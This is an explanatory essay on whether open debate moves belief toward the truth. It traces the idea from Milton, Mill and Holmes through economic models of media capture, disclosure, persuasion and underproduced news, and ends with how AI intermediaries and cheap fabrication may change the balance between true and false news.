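# Power and the marketplace of ideas: economic models of how open debate fails, and what they imply for AI

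## The marketplace of ideas and what it is supposed to do

The marketplace of ideas is the claim that when people may speak freely, competition between ideas moves public belief towards the truth. By analogy with trade, speakers offer opinions, listeners accept or reject them, and over time the better-supported opinions replace the worse ones. Judges, especially in the United States, have used the claim to argue against censorship, and regulators have used it to justify keeping news sources diverse. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) cites counts that found allusions to the marketplace of ideas in 126 Supreme Court opinions and 87 policy documents of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator.

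The case for a marketplace of ideas rests partly on the factual claim that open debate brings beliefs closer to the truth. Whether it does may depend on who speaks, who pays them and who listens. Economists have modeled when open debate works and how it fails. Their models now bear on AI systems as well, since many people ask an AI system their questions and read its answer instead of the sources.

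### From Milton to Holmes

In June 1643, during the English civil war, Parliament introduced a licensing order that let officials censor texts before publication. The order was prompted by alarm at a glut of radical pamphlets, according to Cambridge University Library's *To Know, to Utter, and to Argue Freely*. The poet John Milton protested in November 1644 with *The Areopagitica*, a pamphlet in the form of a speech to Parliament (Jebb, 1918, *Milton and Freedom of Speech*). He imagined truth and falsehood as wrestlers and asked who had ever known Truth "put to the worse in a free and open encounter". His confidence was religious. He wrote that Truth is "strong next to the Almighty" and needs no licensing to win, only room. When he used the language of trade, it was to criticise the licensers, who in his view treated knowledge as a commodity to mark and license like broadcloth. He would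 not have extended his tolerance to Catholicism.

Two centuries later John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, gave four grounds for free speech, which most later defenders draw on. A silenced opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes that he cannot be wrong. A mistaken opinion often holds some part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. If nobody contests a true opinion, people come to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. In time the opinion also loses its meaning and stops affecting how they live. The first two grounds concern whether people arrive at true beliefs, and the other two concern how well they understand the ones they have.

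Mill rejected Milton's faith that truth wins. He called it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has any inherent power to prevail against "the dungeon and the stake", and he listed movements that persecution had put down, including the Lollards and the Hussites. He thought truth's real advantage was that later generations could rediscover it, until it escaped persecution for long enough to establish itself. He also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. In his view, the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, it is doubtful that Mill ever thought open debate must lead people to the truth. He thought it was the best method available, and better than having an arbiter declare what is true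 and suppress the rest.

John Stuart Mill did not base his case for free discussion on commerce. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he wrote that the doctrine of free trade "rests on grounds different from" the principle of individual liberty, though he considered the grounds equally solid. Some of his advice runs against market thinking. He wanted people to encourage whichever opinion on a great open question was in the minority at the time, whereas struggling sellers get no such help from a market. He also noticed that public disapproval can silence people as effectively as law can, if they need the goodwill of others to earn a living.

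Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. brought the market into the argument for free speech in 1919, in a Supreme Court dissent joined by Louis Brandeis. Jacob Abrams and four other Russian immigrants in New York had printed leaflets against American intervention in the Russian civil war, one of which called for a general strike. They received prison sentences of up to twenty years under the Espionage Act, and seven justices upheld the convictions, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States (1919)* recounts. Holmes thought the leaflets "silly" and saw no immediate danger in them. More generally, he argued that society better reaches the good it wants "by free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

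Holmes had changed his mind only recently, after writing opinions that upheld Espionage Act convictions. *Understanding Free Speech Values at the Supreme Court* (Chauvin, 2025) reviews a history by Eric Kasper and Troy Kozma that traces the change. In 1919 Holmes's friend Harold Laski persuaded him to reread Mill's *On Liberty* and arranged for him to meet Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor who had criticised those opinions in print. Holmes wrote the dissent some months later. Mill's book therefore influenced the market metaphor, although Mill did not use the metaphor himself. The phrase "the market place of ideas" came later, in a 1953 opinion by Justice William O. Douglas.

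Holmes's wording is more careful than the slogan that grew out of it. *Marketplace of Ideas*, a legal commentary on the phrase, points out that he called competition the best test of truth but never promised that truth would usually pass it. Milton's "free and open encounter" also differs from market competition. People who have sued for access to newspapers or the airwaves have argued that if gatekeepers turn a speaker away, competition continues but the encounter never takes place.

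A blunter objection is that the analogy makes markets look better than they are. Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, argues that it wrongly assumes both that markets are "free" and that free markets produce truth. The economist Sherman, in *Interrogating the Analogy of the Marketplace of Ideas, Interpreting the First Amendment*, adds that a literal market in ideas was developing as Holmes wrote. Publishers were selling audiences to advertisers, public relations firms were selling persuasion, and the US government had just hired such professionals to win support for the First World War. In this literal market, a buyer with enough money can purchase both the speech and the audience, whereas a speaker in the metaphorical market "sells" by persuading.

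People also defend free speech for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Mill thought it necessary for healthy politics and individual wellbeing, and Blasi (2005), in *Holmes and the Marketplace of Ideas*, stresses its role in controlling abuses of power. Someone who thinks the marketplace of ideas works badly could still oppose censorship on any of these grounds.

### The claim as a proposition about belief

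Gentzkow and Shapiro state the simplest form of the claim behind the marketplace metaphor, which is that people's beliefs converge on the truth when they hear more points of view and hear them defended. Testing this requires a question with a true answer, a measure of how far people's beliefs are from that answer, and a comparison between a more open debate and a less open one.

The strong version of the claim is that false beliefs will die out if debate stays open long enough. Few scholars now hold it, and Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a legal scholar who wrote in 1978 that the assumptions behind the classic theory were "almost universally rejected". The comparative version, which is Mill's, is only that open debate leaves belief nearer the truth than a censor would. An error that survives for decades in a country with a free press is evidence against the strong version, but only weak evidence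 against the comparative one, since a censor might have done worse. Both versions depend to some degree on self-correction, the tendency of open debate to weed out false beliefs without anyone directing it.

### What five reports are worth

Why should hearing more voices bring anyone nearer the truth? The usual answer is statistical, and it runs through Bayesian updating, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. To update in this way is to revise a belief in proportion to how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

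new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose there is a true rumour that a town's water company has concealed a contamination. A resident thinks it improbable and puts the odds at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. Five reporters look into it, and each would publish the story 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. Each published report therefore doubles the resident's odds. The first raises them to 1 to 2, the second makes them even, and if all five publish, they reach 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Five reports are enough to make a doubter fairly sure, even though each reporter would run a false story nearly one time in three.

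Now suppose only one reporter investigated and the other four reprinted her story. The reprints would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so they add no information to hers. The odds double only once, to 1 to 2 (33 per cent), so the resident should still think the rumour is probably false.

A resident who does not know about the copying will treat the five reports as independent and become 89 per cent sure of the rumour. That does no harm here, because the rumour is true, but the same mistake would make him just as sure of a false one. Five independent reporters would all publish a false rumour about once in 400 cases, but if four of them copy the fifth, all five will publish it 30 per cent of the time.

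Silence is also evidence if the resident knows that a reporter looked into the claim and published nothing. Silence is more likely if the claim is false (70 per cent against 40), so it lowers the odds that the claim is true. With a hundred independent reporters and a true claim, about sixty would publish and forty would not, and the odds in favour would pass fifty million to one. If the claim were false, about thirty would publish, and the odds against it would be hundreds of millions to one. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the general result in 1954, and Gentzkow and Shapiro start from it. A rational listener who receives many pieces of evidence will come to believe the true statement and reject the false one, as long as the evidence is informative and the pieces are statistically independent. Independent means that, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, what one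 reporter writes would not help predict what another will write.

### Where the arithmetic can break

The example depends on conditions that real debates often fail to meet, and the easiest to overlook is that sources must be independent. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that extra competitors add little if they all reprint the same wire stories, and that a monopolist could in principle consult many sources and summarise them well. They conclude that a case for competition has to rest on how rivalry affects the incentives to collect, check and report information, rather than on statistics alone. Sources can also be only partly independent. Reporters who share a city, a culture or political views tend to learn the same things and make the same errors, so five of them may provide only as much information as two or three independent reporters.

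Evidence also has to reach people. A story does not change the resident's odds if an editor decides not to run it, or if it appears only in a newsletter he has never heard of. Mill wrote that facts and arguments must be "brought before" the mind to have any effect on it, and that truth has a chance only to the extent that each side of it finds advocates who can get a hearing. Freedom to speak does not guarantee that a side will find advocates or that they will be heard. Someone must also do the work of finding the facts.

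The listener also has to weigh what he hears. A resident who dismisses every report from newspapers he dislikes is in effect treating those reports as equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If he dislikes all five newspapers, his odds will still be 1 to 4 after five reports or fifty. Mill reckoned that ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident, and he put his hope in the habit of hearing objections and correcting mistakes.

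### Some terms, and four positions

Economists have names for the ways these conditions fail. A public good is something that one person can use without using it up, and that it is hard to stop others from using. A reported fact is a fair example, because once a newspaper prints it, any number of people can know it and rivals can repeat it without paying for the reporting. Supply-side distortion is error or slant that comes from what speakers, owners or governments want believed, as when a proprietor keeps his own company's troubles out of his paper. Demand-side distortion comes from what audiences want to hear, as when an editor with no politics of her own plays down a scandal because her readers support the party involved. Gentzkow and Shapiro separate the two because they expect competition to restrain supply-side distortion, while its effect on demand-side distortion is uncertain.

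Power, in its plain sense, is the ability to get one's way, including when other people would have preferred something else. People disagree about whether getting one's way by changing other people's minds counts as using power, and their answer affects how much unequal influence over opinion worries them.

This work has produced four positions on the marketplace of ideas, and a person can hold more than one of them. The first and most hopeful is that competition between independent speakers corrects a good deal of error, because one speaker has reason to expose what another has reason to hide. The second is that open debate produces too little accurate information, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The third is that audiences reward speakers who tell them what they would like to believe, so competition may give them more of what they want to hear. The fourth is that influence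 over opinion follows wealth and position, and that the ideas that win are often those whose backers could best afford to promote them.

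## The case that competition between speakers corrects error

Gentzkow and Shapiro give three reasons why having more independently owned outlets should limit supply-side distortion: the outlets are harder for a government to silence, their owners have different motives, and each outlet has more reason to invest in accurate reporting.

Shleifer (2014), in *Matthew Gentzkow*, a survey of that economist's work, distinguishes two ways competition could help. Each outlet might become more accurate, so that even someone who reads a single newspaper is better informed. Or the outlets might stay as slanted as before, while a reader who samples many of them pieces the truth together. Slanted outlets can quite easily give a fuller picture between them, but only to people who read widely.

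### Why many outlets are harder to silence

Even where a constitution protects the press, a government can put pressure on it. In 1970, after two years of critical coverage in the *Washington Post*, President Nixon ordered White House staff not to see anyone from the paper or return its calls, and to keep favouring its competitors. Two years later, after its first stories about the Watergate scandal, he told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licence. Of the more than thirty Florida stations up for renewal in the next cycle, challengers opposed only the two that the *Post* owned, although no direct evidence ties Nixon to the challenges.

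Suppose a government threatens to cut off any outlet that prints a damaging story. Outlets will weigh the threat differently, because some have little access to lose and some have readers who care a lot about the story. If each outlet independently has a one-in-ten chance of printing the story despite the threat, the chance that at least one prints it is 41 per cent with five outlets and 88 per cent with twenty. One outlet is enough to defeat the threat, provided that others repeat the story and the public hears it.

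That reasoning holds only if outlets differ from one another. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, showed that having many outlets can protect the press from capture even if the outlets are identical and care only about money. Capture is control of a news source by a government or interest that pays, threatens or owns it.

Gentzkow and Shapiro give a simplified version of the model. N outlets all hold the same damaging story, and those that print it split revenue R equally. Keeping the story quiet is worth V to the government, but only if every outlet stays silent, because a single report informs everyone. The government offers each outlet a bribe B, and the outlets decide simultaneously whether to accept.

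It may seem that B need only match what an outlet would earn if all of them printed, which is R/N. But an outlet that expects the others to take the money knows that if it refuses, it will have the story to itself and earn the whole of R. So the story stays buried only if every bribe is at least R, which costs the government at least N × R. The government will pay that only if the total is no more than V. Dividing both sides by N gives the condition for suppression:

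V/N ≥ R

Suppose suppression is worth 100 to the government and the story would earn 15.

| Outlets (N) | V/N | Cost of bribing all of them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | Suppressed |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | Suppressed |
| 6 | 16.7 | 90 | Suppressed |
| 7 | 14.3 | 105 | Published |

With five outlets, the government spends 75 to suppress a story that would have earned the whole industry 15. It has to pay each outlet 15 because an outlet that published while the others stayed silent would earn the full amount. Price-fixing cartels have the same weakness and also become harder to hold together as they add members.

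In Besley and Prat's full version, a government may have to spend 2 to give an owner 1, because the law rules out cash and it must pay indirectly. Each outlet in the example then costs 30 to silence, so the government can afford three but not four. Besley and Prat expect this loss to be lowest for state-owned media, unless their governance guarantees independence as the BBC's does, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward. Until 2003 the FIAT group, which made cars, controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from spending on roads.

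The protection also depends on R. If the story would earn only 5, the same government could buy off twenty outlets, so a press that loses its readers and advertisers is cheaper to capture. N counts only the outlets that have the story. When Besley and Prat let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, a few spent more than the rest, and the government had to pay only those that had found something out. A city with seven newspapers, only two of which investigate, is therefore about as well protected from capture as a city with two.

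Some evidence on prices comes from Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief, bribed judges, politicians and media owners in the 1990s and kept records of what he paid. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to compare the bribes. Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician, and a single channel cost him five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. Prices this high make sense if each outlet can demand as much as it would gain from being the only one to break the story. Even so, Montesinos thought the channels were worth the price, and their owners took the bribes.

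Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30 per cent of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. State ownership and market concentration were both associated with more corruption. These are only correlations, as Besley and Prat acknowledge, and the causation may run the other way if entrenched rulers take over newspapers.

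### The Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the *New York Times* began printing excerpts from the Pentagon Papers, an internal government history of the Vietnam War that it had obtained from a researcher, Daniel Ellsberg. The next day the Justice Department told the paper to stop and, when it refused, won an injunction. Ellsberg then offered the documents to the three main television networks, which turned him down, and to the *Washington Post*, which published them.

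The injunction made the story more valuable to the *Post*. Before it, the *Post* had been rewriting the *Times*'s articles and crediting them. Once the *Times* had to stop, the *Post* had an exclusive and a chance to defend press freedom on its own. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, later recalled that the staff had long wanted the world to mention the two papers in the same breath, and that after the Pentagon Papers it did. The case also supports the assumption that partial suppression is worth little. When the Supreme Court asked whether the government still wanted to block items already in print, its lawyer conceded that doing so would be "futile".

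Even a very small outlet might have been enough. When the *Times* seemed likely to hold back, its executive editor threatened to print the papers in the *Vineyard Gazette*, a tiny newspaper he owned. Larger media would almost certainly have picked them up.

But the government in this case used threats rather than bribes. Bribes cost more with every outlet added, whereas a severe enough threat never has to be carried out, so it costs nothing and can in principle deter seventy outlets as easily as seven. The three networks were presumably afraid of the same legal action that had stopped the *Times*. The threat was limited because the government had to convince judges, and the Supreme Court upheld the newspapers' right to publish. The optimists' best example therefore depended on independent courts as well as on rival newspapers.

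Competition had a clearer effect in 2004, when the government relied on a request. CBS News had photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked its anchor, Dan Rather, for a delay. CBS agreed, but broadcast the pictures two weeks later, after learning that the reporter Seymour Hersh had copies and was about to publish in the *New Yorker*. Rather told viewers that other journalists' plans were part of the reason.

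### Speakers with opposed motives

Newspaper owners have their own interests, and in the nineteenth century most American papers were openly attached to a political party. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, congressmen, mainly Republicans, had taken bribes in exchange for votes. Democratic and independent papers covered the story heavily, while the Republican *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced that the whole story had been proven false. In the first weeks, someone who read only a Republican paper was much less likely to learn the main facts, although many people in large cities read more than one newspaper.

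Later the Republican papers reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones did, and they admitted that the bribery was serious. Gentzkow and Shapiro suppose that the editors expected some readers to hear the facts elsewhere and feared for their own credibility. Whatever the editors' reasons, the change in coverage helped even people who read only one paper.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a listener can learn the truth from people who all want to influence him. In their model, speakers can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a town's water may be clean, slightly contaminated or badly contaminated, and the water company has the test results and wants residents to think the water is clean. If it is clean, the company publishes the results, so sceptical residents fear the worst when it publishes nothing.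 A company with slightly contaminated water therefore has a reason to publish too, since residents would otherwise think the water worse than it is. Only a company with badly contaminated water has nothing to gain by publishing, so residents can infer from its silence that the water is badly contaminated.

So a self-interested speaker can end up revealing everything even without a competitor. But this works only if the resident knows that the company has the results, knows what it would like him to believe, and draws the right conclusion from its silence.

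Competition between speakers can correct a listener's beliefs even when he is not sceptical. Suppose a seller of bottled water has the same test results as the water company and profits from alarm. If residents think the water is cleaner than it is, the seller wants to correct them, and if they think it is dirtier, the company does. Residents need only read what both publish. More generally, the listener learns the truth if he hears every speaker and, whatever the facts are, at least one speaker would rather have them known.

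Each of those conditions can fail. If the seller bottles water from the same contaminated source, neither company wants the contamination known. Similarly, two parties that took money from the same donor may both keep quiet about him. Half the town may hear only the company and the other half only the seller, which Gentzkow and Shapiro compare to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and half only the defence. If the speakers can forge results, residents may face two contradictory reports and have no way to choose between them. The result also depends on having enough speakers on opposite sides, so it does not imply that adding one more speaker always brings belief nearer to the truth.

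### When rivals prefer silence

Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell one drug. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, however poor the odds. The other half will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either say nothing or run a test that shows every patient whether its own drug will work for them.

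If both companies say nothing, the cautious patients buy neither drug and the companies split the rest, so each sells to 25 per cent of all patients. If only one company reveals, it sells to the 20 per cent of patients in both groups for whom its drug works. The remaining undemanding patients, 40 per cent of the total, buy from its silent rival. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent.

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. It gets 25 per cent instead of 20 if the rival is silent, and 40 instead of 34 if the rival reveals. So neither reveals anything, although each would sell more if both did. Competition therefore leaves patients ignorant, whereas two colluding companies would agree to inform them.

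The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each would then publish its rival's failures, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the speakers want, only if each speaker alone could supply any additional information that all of them could supply together.

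This condition helps to separate promising cases from poor ones. Two newspapers covering the same city hall come fairly close to meeting it, since either could in principle obtain what the other has, and so do election candidates who can research each other's records. A manufacturer with private safety data is far from meeting it, because no rival can obtain the data. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that information costs nothing to produce, that everyone sees it, and that no speaker can drown out another with useless messages. The result no longer holds if speakers take turns, because a speaker may keep quiet for fear of provoking further disclosures from a rival.

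### Why outlets invest in accuracy

Newspapers have long spent money to be first with the news. They used relays of horses, carrier pigeons and fast schooners that met ships offshore, and some shot down their competitors' pigeons. The expense is puzzling because rivals can repeat a scoop within hours.

Gentzkow and Shapiro explain it by reputation. Suppose some outlets always find the story if there is one, while others must pay to investigate, and readers cannot tell which kind they are reading. If the only outlet prints no story, readers cannot tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked, so an outlet that must pay to investigate can skip the work without harming its reputation. If readers can also see a competitor that reports every story, they will notice what the first outlet missed. The first outlet then has a reason to pay for reporting, as long as the cost is not too high. The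 same comparison exposes inaccurate reports, which a monopolist could print with less risk.

The competitor does not need to share the outlet's customers. Few people choose between the *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times*, but both papers cover national news, and what one reports soon reaches readers of the other. Gentzkow and Shapiro call this competition in the information market, as opposed to the product market, where firms compete for sales. Competition in the information market is what disciplines reporting, so the number of newspapers sold locally can understate the competition that matters.

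In 2004 CBS broadcast a report on George W. Bush's service in the National Guard that relied on forged documents. Conservative bloggers, who hardly competed with CBS for viewers, exposed the forgery. ABC, which did compete with CBS, was among the first large outlets to mention the allegations. CBS eventually apologised in prime time, and several of those responsible lost their jobs. Shapiro said in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* that with many independent voices "the truth will come out eventually", and that there might have been no such response if CBS had owned everything. Gentzkow and Shapiro had already formally modelled this idea in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005). In their model, competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, as can independent evidence about the facts. They presented data consistent with both predictions.

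Exposing an error damages a speaker most when the error is plain, as with a forged document. Misleading emphasis is hard to prove, and an audience that likes a programme's slant may not mind being told about it.

### How hard it is for one outlet to lead opinion

An owner with strong views might still hope to change public opinion. Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia (2002), in *When Can a News Organization Lead Public Opinion*, modelled a news organisation in which a reporter files a story, an editor decides whether to run it, and an owner can reward or punish the editor. All three care to some degree about career or profit and to some degree about ideology. By the paper's definition, the organisation leads opinion if a report changes what the audience chooses and the last person who could have stopped the report cared mainly about ideology.

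It is difficult for a news organisation to lead its audience to a new view. The audience must be uncertain enough to pay attention, and the report must contradict what the audience already believed. Leading is impossible if the organisation has no credibility, if the owner controls the editor and cares mainly about ratings or sales, or if the owner, editor and reporter want conflicting things. A liberal reporter, for example, may work for a conservative owner or one who thinks only of sales. Competition adds to the difficulty, because with each rival source, people give up more by paying attention to this one.

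The barriers are lower for owners who can afford to ignore ratings, because they escape the market pressure. In the model, such an owner can lead the audience if their interests match and the editor does not resist. The audience in the model also correctly anticipates how reporters and editors behave, so an audience that misjudges them has less protection. Nobody in the model prints false stories, so it is unclear how well the same barriers would work against fabrication. Competition for attention makes it harder for dishonest outlets to plant an error, but also harder for honest ones to correct it.

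### Coase's question

Many people who support regulating the sale of food or medicine oppose regulating newspapers. The economist Ronald Coase asked why in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974). He saw no reason to think officials are more competent or less self-interested when they regulate goods than when they regulate ideas, and so no reason to trust them with one but not the other.

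His explanation was that intellectuals earn their living in the market for ideas, think highly of it, and prefer regulation to fall on other people. He pointed to the British press, which supported the BBC's monopoly because commercial broadcasters would have competed with newspapers for advertising. The newspapers also kept the BBC from broadcasting news before 7 p.m. American newspapers, despite their devotion to the First Amendment, had rarely objected when the government regulated what broadcasters aired.

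Coase also argued that the usual economic reasons for regulation apply more strongly to ideas than to goods, because someone who spreads an idea isn't paid for the good it does or charged for the harm, and because the public is hardly better at judging economic policy than at judging food. Newspaper articles and political speeches contain many misleading statements, yet people would immediately reject a Federal Press Commission modelled on the agency that polices false advertising. Coase did not recommend such a commission. He asked economists to apply one view of government to both markets, which might mean regulating goods less, ideas more, or some of each.

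Optimists can answer this with the capture model. Officials have a far greater personal stake in a story that could remove them from office than in the quality of soap. Gentzkow and Shapiro observe that the US government has little interest in controlling most news on most days, but has intervened in wars and scandals, when voters most needed accurate information. Coase himself allowed that the same considerations could carry different weights in different markets. But this answer is strongest for news about the government itself, and gives much less reason to distrust officials who act against, say, false claims for a cancer cure.

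Coase also thought that the public was often more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself, and that writers and speakers therefore earn their living from controversy. If he was right, rivals may have good reason to expose each other's errors but little reason to let an argument end.

### What the case needs

For competition to correct error, there must be enough separately owned outlets investigating the same matters independently. In the mid-2000s, Gentzkow and Shapiro asked mayors' offices in 40 American cities how many independent outlets regularly attended their press conferences. The smallest cities typically had four or five, and the larger ones about ten. With the illustrative figures above, a mayor could buy off the press in the small cities but not in the large ones. Nobody knows the real values of V and R for a city hall, but having fewer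 outlets leaves a smaller margin of safety. Outlets that all rely on one AI system should count as a single outlet.

For competition to correct error, there must also be courts or other limits on what a government can threaten, evidence that rivals can obtain and outsiders can check, and listeners who hear the other side, if only because their usual outlet has to repeat it. Outlets must also gain sales or reputation from printing the truth, or none will give up a bribe to do so. Gentzkow and Shapiro say explicitly that competition produces truth in their account because they assume consumers value it more than falsehood or suppression.

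## The case that accurate information is underproduced

Even an outlet whose readers value the truth may earn too little to pay for reporting it, because most people who benefit from a story never pay the outlet that found it. Suppose that investigating the town's water company costs £50,000, and that knowing the truth about the water is worth £1 to each of 200,000 residents. A newspaper that investigates sells 20,000 extra copies, at a profit of £1 each, before other papers repeat the story. It loses £30,000 on work worth £200,000 to the town, so an editor who foresees the loss will not investigate.

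The newspaper loses money because news is a public good, which people can use and pass on without paying. A paywall recovers some of the cost but shuts out people whom the paper could have informed at no extra cost. Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others, states the general rule that private firms supply too little of a public good and, where they can restrict its use, do so inefficiently. Corrections are underproduced for the same reason, since whoever checks a rumour bears the whole cost while everyone who would have believed it benefits.

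Not every kind of information is underproduced. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, accept that firms can spend too much on information when the reward comes from having it first. The carrier pigeons and fast schooners that newspapers once used may be an example. A newspaper that beat its rivals by an hour took some of their sales, but readers learned the news only an hour sooner.

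For a long time, advertising paid for much of the reporting that readers' payments did not cover. Newspapers attracted readers with news and sold their attention to advertisers, an arrangement that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call peculiar but workable. Search engines and social media then drew away much of that attention, partly by showing people news that newspapers had gathered.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

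In 1980 Stiglitz and the economist Sanford Grossman studied a similar problem in financial markets. They showed that prices cannot reveal all the information that people must pay to gather.

Suppose a survey of the wheat fields costs £10,000 and shows that the harvest will be poor. A trader who pays for it will want to buy wheat before the price rises. But if her first orders push the price up to the level a poor harvest justifies, she has to buy at that level and makes no profit to cover the survey. Everyone else can infer the poor harvest from the price without paying. Traders who expect this will not commission surveys. The price will then contain no information about the harvest, and a survey will become profitable again.

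A market in which prices reveal everything cannot last if information is costly. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can reveal costly information only in part. They must leave enough uncertainty for the people who pay for information to earn back the cost.

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and sources and answers in its own words. It could affect newspapers much as a fully revealing price affects the wheat trader. If it passed on every finding immediately and perfectly, nobody would need to visit the newspaper that made the finding. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that the only information left in circulation would be what people can get for free.

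### A market in true and false news

The model has a pool of true information and a pool of false information. Outlets add to both pools, and both shrink at a rate δ as news goes out of date. If δ is 10 per cent a month, a pool of 100 true stories needs about ten new ones each month to stay the same size.

A fraction ω of readers, called informed, can recognise false stories without effort and ignore them. The rest cannot tell true stories from false ones. Both groups spend more time reading when there is more to read, but each extra story adds less time than the one before. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly reading time responds to the amount of news.

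In the model, outlets earn money in proportion to the time readers spend on them. AI intermediaries and other platforms take a fraction λ of all reading time, leaving outlets the rest. A true story can attract both informed and uninformed readers, but a false one attracts only the uninformed. A false story costs a fraction θ of what a true one costs, because making up a story is cheaper than investigating one. The model also covers propagandists by counting their political gains as income.

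### When lies pay

Imagine that every story is true, and that one outlet considers printing a false one. Write v_I and v_U for the value that informed and uninformed readers place on new information. A true story earns in proportion to ωv_I + (1−ω)v_U, and a false one earns only the part that comes from uninformed readers, (1−ω)v_U. The lie does not pay if that part, as a share of the whole, is smaller than θ. Rearranging gives the condition for a market with only true information:

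ωv_I θ > (1−ω)v_U(1−θ)

If both groups value news equally, v_I and v_U cancel, leaving ωθ > (1−ω)(1−θ). The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − ω − θ + ωθ, so the condition reduces to:

ω + θ > 1

Lies stay out of the market as long as the share of readers they can fool is smaller than the ratio of their cost to the cost of the truth.

Suppose half the readers are informed, and the last true story that an outlet finds worth producing earns £100 and costs £100. A false story would earn £50. If θ is 0.6, the false story costs £60, so the outlet would lose £10 by publishing it, and outlets keep to true stories. If θ is 0.4, the false story costs £40, and the outlet gains £10 by publishing it.

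Lies do not then take over completely. As outlets switch to lies, true stories become scarce, and each one gets more of the informed readers' time. The switching stops when the two kinds of story are equally profitable. With equal valuations, the false share of new stories at that point is:

1 − [ωθ ÷ ((1−ω)(1−θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

With half the readers informed and σ at 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their diagrams, the formula gives these results:

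| Cost of a lie relative to the truth (θ) | ω + θ | False share of new stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 94% |

A modest fall in the cost of lying can therefore take a market from no lies to mostly lies. The steepness of the change depends on σ, which nobody has measured for this purpose. If σ were 0.1, the false share at θ = 0.4 would be 36 per cent instead of 56.

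Outlets in this mixed equilibrium earn the same whether they lie or tell the truth, so the equilibrium doesn't determine which ones lie. A newspaper that prints only the truth can survive alongside a website that prints only fabricated stories.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to lower θ, because it makes fabrication very cheap and does less to cut the cost of investigation. They are less sure about ω, because AI can both disguise lies and help readers detect them. They presume the first effect is stronger, partly because people do not verify everything they read. If they are wrong, the benefit could be large, since a reliable AI system that many uninformed readers consulted would make those readers informed. But it would need to reach nearly everyone. If a lie cost a tenth as much to produce as the truth, more than nine in ten readers would have to recognise it before lying became unprofitable.

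The model's informed readers get their skill without effort. *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”* (Li, 2025), a published comment on the model, suggests letting people choose whether to spend time or use tools to check claims. When there are no lies, readers gain nothing by checking, so those who find it an effort would stop, and few people would catch the first liar. Unless enough people can spot lies without effort, a wholly truthful market cannot last, for much the same reason that a fully revealing price cannot.

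Li also notes that liars can choose their audience. A false story aimed at the people most likely to believe it may fool some who would normally count as informed. In the model's terms, ω is then lower among the people the liar reaches than in the whole population.

The two economists developed the argument in a second essay, *Information in the Age of AI*, for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). It distinguishes between a truthful market, a mixed one, and a collapse in which only lies remain. In a 2026 interview, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz placed society in the mixed outcome, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worried that it was heading for collapse. Stiglitz's judgement is hard to dispute but fairly uninformative, because any market that contains some profitable lies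 counts as mixed. Ventura-Bolet's depends on how fast θ is falling and what is happening to ω, and neither economist offered estimates.

### What diverted traffic does

The fraction λ does not appear in the condition for a truthful market, because an AI intermediary that takes readers' time away from outlets reduces the earnings of true and false stories in the same proportion. In the model, diverted traffic therefore reduces the amount of both true and false news without increasing the share that is false.

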